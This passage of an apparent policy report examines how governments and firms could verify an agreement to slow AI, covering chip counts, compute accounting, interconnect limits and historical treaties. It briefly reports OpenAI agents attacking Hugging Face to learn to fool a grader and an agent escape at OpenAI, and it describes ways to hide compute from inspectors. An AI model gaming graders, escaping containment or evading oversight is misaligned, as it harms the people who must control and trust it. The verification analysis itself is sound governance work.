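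Cloud companies could provide evidence of whether developers have slowed, and developers can't easily do without them. Anthropic, for example, rents chips from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI rents them from Microsoft and Oracle. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer is using and can measure the power they draw and the data that flows between them without reading the customer's code. It could report these totals to an auditor with little new equipment. But it may not know what the chips are computing, and it can't see what developers such as Meta run in their own data centers. Google also competes with Anthropic, so the auditor should keep the figures confidential.

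### How many chips a secret run would need

An agreement between governments would probably have to start with counting chips. The number needed for a training run follows from three quantities: C, the total number of operations in the run; s, the most operations a chip can do in a second; and u, the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

chips × days = C / (86,400 × s × u).

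A training run of 10²⁷ operations would be a thousand times the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and his colleagues. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 40% of that is a reasonable figure for a well-run training job. At that rate, the run would need about 29 million chip-days, or 290,000 chips for 100 days.

Neither government publishes a count of the AI chips in its country. Suppose China has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s and the United States has seven times as many, which is Dan Wang's estimate of the ratio. The run would occupy 19% of China's chips but less than 3% of America's. Each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so the run would draw roughly 400 megawatts, about as much as 330,000 American homes use.

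Suppose inspectors can account for 99% of the chips in each country. The missing 1% in China is 15,000 chips, which would take more than five years to finish the run. In the United States it is 105,000 chips, which would take about nine months. At the same level of accuracy, China would have much more reason to worry than the United States, and its negotiators could reasonably demand a stricter count of American chips than they offered of their own. If inspectors could account for only 95% of China's chips, the missing 75,000 could finish the run in about 13 months.

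Inspectors could start counting chips right away. They would need each side's list of its chips, access to the data centers, and cameras to confirm that no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory onward to searching for secret data centers, because the supply chain is narrow and one training run can be spread over many sites. If the run above were divided among 58 sites of 5,000 chips each, each site would draw only about 7 megawatts, which is not unusual for a data center. A count would miss chips that smugglers moved before it began, and it would not show what the declared chips are being used for.

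A server could also estimate a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometers away. The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software to estimate location this way. The method requires no site visits and reveals only roughly where a chip is. Stopping a government from tampering with a chip it owns is much harder than writing the software.

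### Finding out what chips are doing

Most later work on checking the use of chips builds on Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after an AI model. Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the neural network held in their memory. The developer would keep records of how it trained each network. An inspector would later collect snapshots from a sample of chips and check that the training described in the records could have produced them. Somebody would also watch the supply chain, so that nobody could stockpile chips that don't take snapshots.

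A large run is easy to catch this way, provided inspectors can sample its chips. In the example above, a randomly chosen Chinese chip has a 19% chance of being part of the run at a random moment while it lasts. Inspectors making 22 random checks during the run would have a 99% chance of catching it, since the chance that every check misses is 0.81²², or about 1%. In the United States, where the run is a smaller share of all computing, they would need about 165 checks. The hard parts are making the snapshots trustworthy and proving from the records what a chip did without revealing how the developer trains its models.

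Scher and Thiergart describe a fuller version of this, called compute accounting. A data center declares everything its chips did. Inspectors re-run part of that work and compare the results, and the data center shows that it doesn't have enough unverified chip time left for a forbidden run. In the example, the whole country's unverified total would have to stay below 29 million chip-days. The re-running has to happen in a data center that both governments trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order."

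Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the connections between chips especially promising. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange corrections to its parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of corrections can take up 2 terabytes. Chips that answer customers' questions only need to send out text. If a group of 128 chips produces 100,000 words or word fragments a second, at about 4 bytes each, it sends out 0.4 megabytes a second. At that rate, a single set of corrections would take 58 days to send. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within each group and only slow ones between groups, without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access.

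Better compression would weaken such a limit. The limit also does much less to restrict post-training, in which a model spends most of its time producing attempts at tasks. The network traffic from those attempts looks a lot like the traffic from serving customers. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that future agreements might need to cover post-training and everyday use. Agreements already need to cover both, because so much progress now comes from post-training.

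A more ambitious idea is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the work its owner had declared, or control which other chips the chip may connect to. Inspectors could then check compliance without seeing the model. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. The case is the weak point, because a government could spend years looking for a way to open one without destroying the chip.

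The last resort is to switch the chips off. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues would require owners to power down any hardware that inspectors couldn't otherwise verify, and inspectors would keep confirming in person that it stayed off. This would work today and requires no information from the chips, but the owner loses all the income they could have produced.

### Six layers of checking

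*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, recommends combining six largely independent methods. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. If each method had a 50% chance of missing a given violation and the methods were fully independent, the chance that all six would miss it would be 1 in 64. With just the three that rely on people, it would be 1 in 8.

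The methods would be less independent in practice. All three hardware methods would miss an unregistered chip, so a government with a secret stock of chips could evade half the system at once. Using all the methods together is still much better than using any one, especially because a government that hid its chips would need many people to install and run them.

Baker and colleagues write that states could "eventually" verify compliance, but that many of the devices this requires don't yet exist or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them. Scher and Thiergart said much the same in 2024. In July 2026 the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" still thought the world lacked the necessary tools. An early agreement is still possible, because inspectors can make up for much of the missing technology if governments let them in, but it would have to be more intrusive than one that waited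 for better devices.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues, examines several possible agreements and how states could check compliance with each. They stress that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether it can be verified. Negotiators might therefore do better to choose a cruder, verifiable limit when they can't check a well-designed one.

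### Satellites, power and spies

Some checks need no permission from the other side. Satellites can photograph data centers and their cooling equipment, and Epoch AI uses such images, along with public permits, to estimate the capacity of large American sites. Infrared images can show waste heat, and power company records can show when a site's consumption changes. These methods are ready now and work well for finding large new sites or confirming that a site has shut down. They work poorly for determining whether a busy site is training models or serving customers, since both use power. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could expose a government determined to disguise its work.

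Intelligence agencies can go further, by recruiting insiders, intercepting messages or breaking into computers. They may be the only way to learn about a secret project if nobody in it will talk to inspectors. But an agency that reveals its evidence may lose the source, and if it keeps the evidence secret, other governments have to trust its claims. Hacking into a data center to gather information is also hard to distinguish from preparing to sabotage it. Companies can't lawfully do any of this to each other, though they can buy satellite pictures.

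### Openness and security

Coe and Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that better inspection doesn't always make a deal possible, because inspections can expose military secrets. If one side needs more openness to be reassured than the other can safely allow, no agreement will be acceptable to both, even if both would be better off with less arming. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three arms races that account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries.

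Anthropic's redactions are a commercial example of the same problem. The evidence that would best convince a rival that Anthropic had slowed down, such as its rate of algorithmic progress, would also help the rival speed up. A company can solve much of this by giving its secrets to an evaluator who tells competitors only whether the company is within the limit. If the evaluator leaks them, the company loses money and can sue.

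The evaluator then becomes a target, and one with permanent access to all five American developers would be among the best targets in the world for anyone spying on AI. In March 2026 attackers stole a key to METR's account for using public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes that they got nothing sensitive but calls both incidents near-misses. To limit the damage from a leak, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and researchers refer to the most secret models by codename.

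Between the United States and China, a leak could destroy a military advantage that no court can restore. Even counting chips carries some danger, because inspectors who visit every data center learn the locations of possible targets. This is a problem if each side also threatens to sabotage the other's projects. Chips that report only their approximate location are safer in this respect, as are devices that give only a yes-or-no result. Some existing chips can run a test that both sides have approved while keeping each side's secrets from the other, but Scher and Thiergart warn that a government may be able to defeat these protections.

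They also suggest that an AI system that both sides trust could inspect everything and report only whether the rules were kept. If this worked, it would nearly eliminate the conflict between openness and security. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool a grader, so a government would need very good evidence before it trusted a similar system to guard its secrets and judge its rival.

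### Better algorithms

Every check based on compute gets weaker with time. Newer chips do more work for the same money, so an agreement has to count computing power rather than chips. Better algorithms are a bigger problem, because they let the same chips produce a more capable model. Scher and his colleagues cite a yearly drop of two-thirds in the compute needed to train a given model. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take about a ninth as many in two years. The 15,000 Chinese chips that inspectors had missed could then train it in seven months instead of more than five years, and the 105,000 missing American chips could do so in one month instead of nine.

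Governments could respond by lowering the limit every year, but inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, including many that belong to universities and ordinary businesses. Governments could also ban research into better algorithms, though this research is the hardest activity to detect. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's proposed legislation would review its compute thresholds at least once a year and eventually replace them with thresholds based on what models can do.

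A limit on capability doesn't weaken as algorithms improve, but checking it means testing the developer's best model and confirming that the developer has no better one. American companies have begun to give outsiders the access this requires. The United States and China could rely on counting chips for a few years at most, and by the end of that time each government would have to let the other's inspectors examine the models themselves.

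## What earlier agreements between firms and between states show

Rivals have agreed to hold back dangerous technologies before, though none of those technologies was quite like AI, which is a valuable product, a fast-moving field of research and partly software. Apart from the carmakers' pact on smog controls, which ended in a consent decree, these are some of the best-documented cases:

| Agreement | Who had to agree | What it limited | Who checked | What cheating paid |
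|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-splicing moratorium, 1974–75 | Biologists everywhere | Two kinds of experiment | Nobody | Being first to publish |
| DNA screening consortium, since 2009 | Companies that make DNA to order | Sales of dangerous sequences | The consortium, when a company joins | Lower costs and faster delivery |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, since 1979 | US owners of nuclear plants | Unsafe operation | Visiting engineers | Savings on staff and repairs |
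| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922–36 | Five naval powers | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Each navy's own observers | A stronger fleet |
| Biological Weapons Convention, since 1975 | Most of the world's governments | All biological weapons | Nobody | A secret weapon |
| US–Soviet missile treaty of 1987 | Two governments | Medium-range missiles | Resident inspectors and satellites | A few extra missiles |
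| Montreal Protocol, since 1987 | Eventually every government | Chemicals that destroy ozone | Governments' own reports and air samples | Cheaper chemicals |

### The gene-splicing moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some feared that an altered strain could spread disease. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. The delay was to last until scientists understood the hazards better or could keep the new molecules from spreading.

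Nobody inspected the laboratories, but Berg (2004) recalled in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that the recombinant DNA moratorium was "universally observed." It lasted about seven months, until scientists meeting at Asilomar in California decided that the work should resume under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health issued the guidelines in 1976. It could enforce them by withholding money because it paid for most of the research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The field was only a few years old and moving quickly, according to Katja Grace's case study of the conference, so rapid progress alone doesn't make a pause impossible.

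Money made restraint harder. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, by the historian Doogab Yi (2025), describes how Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing during the moratorium, naming as inventors two scientists who had signed the letter. Several groups then raced to clone the gene for insulin. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified. His colleagues kept working with the results after learning of the breach, though they eventually destroyed them. Herbert Boyer, one of the two inventors, had co-founded Genentech, which won the race. The company avoided the guidelines by having chemists build the insulin gene from scratch.

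Genentech's way around the rules was also safer, because an artificial gene can't carry a hidden virus. An AI developer that gets around a limit on computing power may still build a model as dangerous as the one the limit was meant to delay. The insulin race is a closer parallel to AI than the moratorium, and Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work on issues complicated by economic self-interest. The biologists were also lucky that the danger soon proved to be small, and the NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978. A pause in AI might produce evidence that the danger is large, and then nobody would know when to end it.

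### Companies that screen DNA orders

Companies make DNA to order, and a customer could use it to build a virus. In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London apartment. In 2009 five large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check their customers and compare orders with a database of dangerous organisms. The consortium had 23 members by 2022, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). A company has to prove that its screening works only when it joins.

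Screening costs money that competitors can save by not screening. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (Diggans and Leproust, 2019) was written at Twist Bioscience, a member of the consortium. It explains that DNA keeps getting cheaper while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed, partly because highly trained staff have to examine false alarms. Companies with thin profit margins therefore have a strong reason not to screen.

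*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites an expert estimate that 20% of orders still go unscreened. Screening the other 80% doesn't stop 80% of attackers, because an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't check. Consortium members warn one another about worrying orders, but companies outside the consortium don't receive the warnings.

The US government took 17 years to back screening with penalties. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who spends federal life-science money to buy DNA from suppliers with verified screening. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that it doesn't cover private buyers. A supplier with only private customers can therefore still save money by not screening. Major American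 suppliers want a law that covers everyone. So do the heads of the major AI laboratories, according to GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*.

This is discouraging for a voluntary AI slowdown, because the consortium requires so little of its members, who can still sell nearly everything their customers want. If they need a law to remove a small cost disadvantage, AI developers would need one much more before giving up months of progress.

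The prospects abroad are slightly better. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks foreign suppliers may adopt screening without a treaty to keep selling to Americans. But American AI customers have less leverage over Chinese developers, because many of these customers use open-weight models they can download for free.

### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

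In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, on the advice of a panel set up by President Carter, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams of experienced engineers, many of them on loan from other utilities, to inspect each plant about every two years. INPO grades the plants and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives.

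The utilities joined because an accident at one plant would hurt them all, according to a description of INPO published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Part of that harm is financial, because American law requires every reactor owner to help pay for a serious accident at any other reactor. Jack Devanney, a blogger who favors nuclear power, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

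Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, regards self-regulation in this industry as a surprising success, but INPO also needed the NRC, which had the power to close a plant, a power INPO lacked. For years INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the utility a scathing assessment, and the utility's top executives soon left.

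AI developers also share a reputation, and another escape like the one at OpenAI would hurt them all. But most utilities served separate regions when they founded INPO. They ran similar reactors and had few secrets, so they lost little by letting a competitor's engineer inspect a plant. Running reactors well also made them money, because the reactors spent less time shut down. INPO has never limited how many reactors a company builds, so it is a better model for setting safety standards than for slowing AI development.

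Congress could copy the insurance arrangement by making every frontier developer pay part of the damages from any developer's accident. That would give Anthropic a direct financial interest in how OpenAI contains its agents. It would do less about the worst catastrophes, which might leave nobody able to pay or collect damages.

Other industries have found INPO hard to copy. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered recommending a similar body for offshore drilling, alongside strong federal regulation (Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010)). The oil companies founded a safety center the next year, but placed it inside their own lobbying group.

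### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan planned more battleships than they could comfortably afford. In November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 large warships, half of them unfinished. The resulting treaty limited American, British and Japanese battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3, gave France and Italy smaller shares, and stopped most new construction for ten years.

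Japan accepted third place in naval strength partly because the treaty also limited the much richer United States, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. China might accept second place in AI for the same reason if it expected to fall further behind without an agreement. But its developers have so far kept pace with far fewer chips.

The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. Smaller violations were easier to conceal: several Japanese and Italian cruisers were heavier than the rules allowed, and the British found this out about one of them, the *Gorizia*, when it came to Gibraltar for repairs in 1936.

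The larger problem was the building that the treaty allowed. Britain wanted 70 cruisers, far more than the United States or Japan would accept, so the negotiators gave up on limiting their number. They capped only the size of each cruiser, at 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns, and that maximum soon became the standard design (Naval Gazing, a history blog, 2018). The United States also converted two of its unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, which would later make battleships obsolete. The political scientist Hedley Bull later urged arms negotiators to learn from such side effects.

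The first naval treaty pushed states to compete on types of ship whose numbers it did not limit, and a cap on training runs would likewise push AI developers to compete on post-training and better algorithms. The naval powers extended their limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines in 1930, eight years after the first treaty, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*.

 AI moves too fast for that kind of repair. Eight years ago, the best language models could barely write a coherent paragraph.

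Still, the treaty saved a lot of money and delayed a battleship race for more than a decade. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares the treaty's exit terms with those of several later ones, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol. The terms mainly cover what happens when one state wants to leave, and none of the treaties sets conditions for ending the whole agreement. The biologists' letter of 1974 did set such conditions, and an AI pause would need them too.

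### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons, but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it, signed it in 1972, and then expanded its own weapons program. Biopreparat, an organization that publicly made vaccines and medicines, secretly developed weapons. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, 2012) describes an enterprise that employed tens of thousands of people.

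In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons program, defected to Britain in 1989 and provided much better evidence. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

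Germ weapons are unreliable and hard to control, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that their limited military value made restraint easier. The Soviet Union cheated anyway, perhaps because some of its officials thought the Americans were cheating too. The United States had in fact ended its offensive program, but the historian Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence encouraged the mistake by feeding Moscow false reports of secret weapons work. In a stag hunt, each side does best to cooperate only if it expects the other to, so convincing a rival that you are cheating gives it a strong reason to cheat as well.

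A biological weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory, and prohibited AI research could be similarly hard to distinguish from permitted research. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also compares the difficulty of verifying limits on AI to that of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. The comparison fits algorithms better than data centers, which are harder to hide. A treaty that banned research into better algorithms without requiring inspections would repeat the convention's main weakness.

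Governments spent years negotiating an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and expose American biotechnology companies' secrets. AI companies would have even more valuable secrets to protect from inspectors.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to check their first limits on nuclear missiles, set in 1972. Their 1987 treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers outright, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them while each other's inspectors watched.

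Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. The Americans could measure and scan what came out of the gate but couldn't go inside, which gave them the evidence they needed without showing them how the Soviet Union built missiles. The proposed limits on connections between groups of AI chips would work on the same principle.

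Hiding a few missiles would have gained the United States or the Soviet Union very little, because each had more than 10,000 long-range nuclear warheads. A hidden AI project could matter much more, especially if AI were close to speeding up its own development. An AI treaty would therefore have to catch smaller violations than the missile treaty did.

The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty expired in 2001. According to the United States, Russia began testing a banned missile later that decade, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. An inspection system for AI would have to last as long as the limits it was checking.

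### How national rules led to the Montreal Protocol

Refrigerators and spray cans once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but most European countries did much less. American producers faced the threat of further rules at home, so they had a reason to want the same rules for their foreign competitors.

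DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had long opposed further regulation and had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it came out in favor of international limits and revived the research. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recounts in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) how pressure at home and bargaining abroad reinforced each other. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments phased them out. Poorer countries got more time to comply and, from 1990, funding. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and eventually every country joined.

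An American limit on AI could start a similar sequence. If Congress imposed a waiting period, American developers would have a new reason to support a deal that also bound Moonshot and Alibaba. They could also lobby Congress to repeal it, which might be easier. DuPont had less to lose, because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and it could expect to sell the substitutes. More capable models are the main product of a company like Anthropic. During a slowdown, it could sell more access to its existing models, but customers might not accept that as a substitute.

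The ozone problem also had unusually favorable economics. The economist Scott Barrett cites an American government estimate that the protocol would bring the United States benefits worth $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if the United States had acted alone, it would have gained about $1.4 trillion for the same cost. Cutting CFCs was therefore worthwhile for the Americans whatever other countries did, which made the problem easier than a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Few people in Washington think the United States would benefit from slowing AI if other countries did not.

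Cheating still occurred. Emissions of one banned CFC began rising after 2012, which scientists who measure the atmosphere reported in 2018. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the reports. A six-year delay is tolerable for a gas that damages the ozone layer slowly but would be far too long for AI. Also, no measurement comparable to an air sample can show how much AI research the whole world is doing.

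### The talks that failed

These cases make agreement look easier than it is, because signed treaties leave more records than failed talks, and talks that never began leave almost none. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) drew lessons for AI from agreements on nuclear security, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls. They looked for violations as well as successes, but studying existing agreements can't show how often governments tried to reach one and failed.

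Some efforts to negotiate nuclear controls failed or fell short. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused. By 1963 the two governments were close to a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would allow no more than three. They instead banned tests everywhere except underground, where both kept testing. The two countries did not sign a missile treaty with thorough inspections on Soviet soil until 1987, 41 years after the first proposal.

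High compliance does not necessarily mean that an agreement changed behavior. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that governments often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the governments would have done anyway. The White House Accord could have high compliance for the same reason.

Much of the literature on AI agreements draws on comparisons with nuclear weapons, but scholars tend to agree that competition in AI isn't simply an arms race, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Missile treaties also differ from an agreement to slow AI because they didn't require either government to hold back one of its most valuable industries.

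A violation that nobody discovers looks like compliance. If Pasechnik and later defectors had not exposed the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, people might now cite the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that governments will keep a treaty without inspections.
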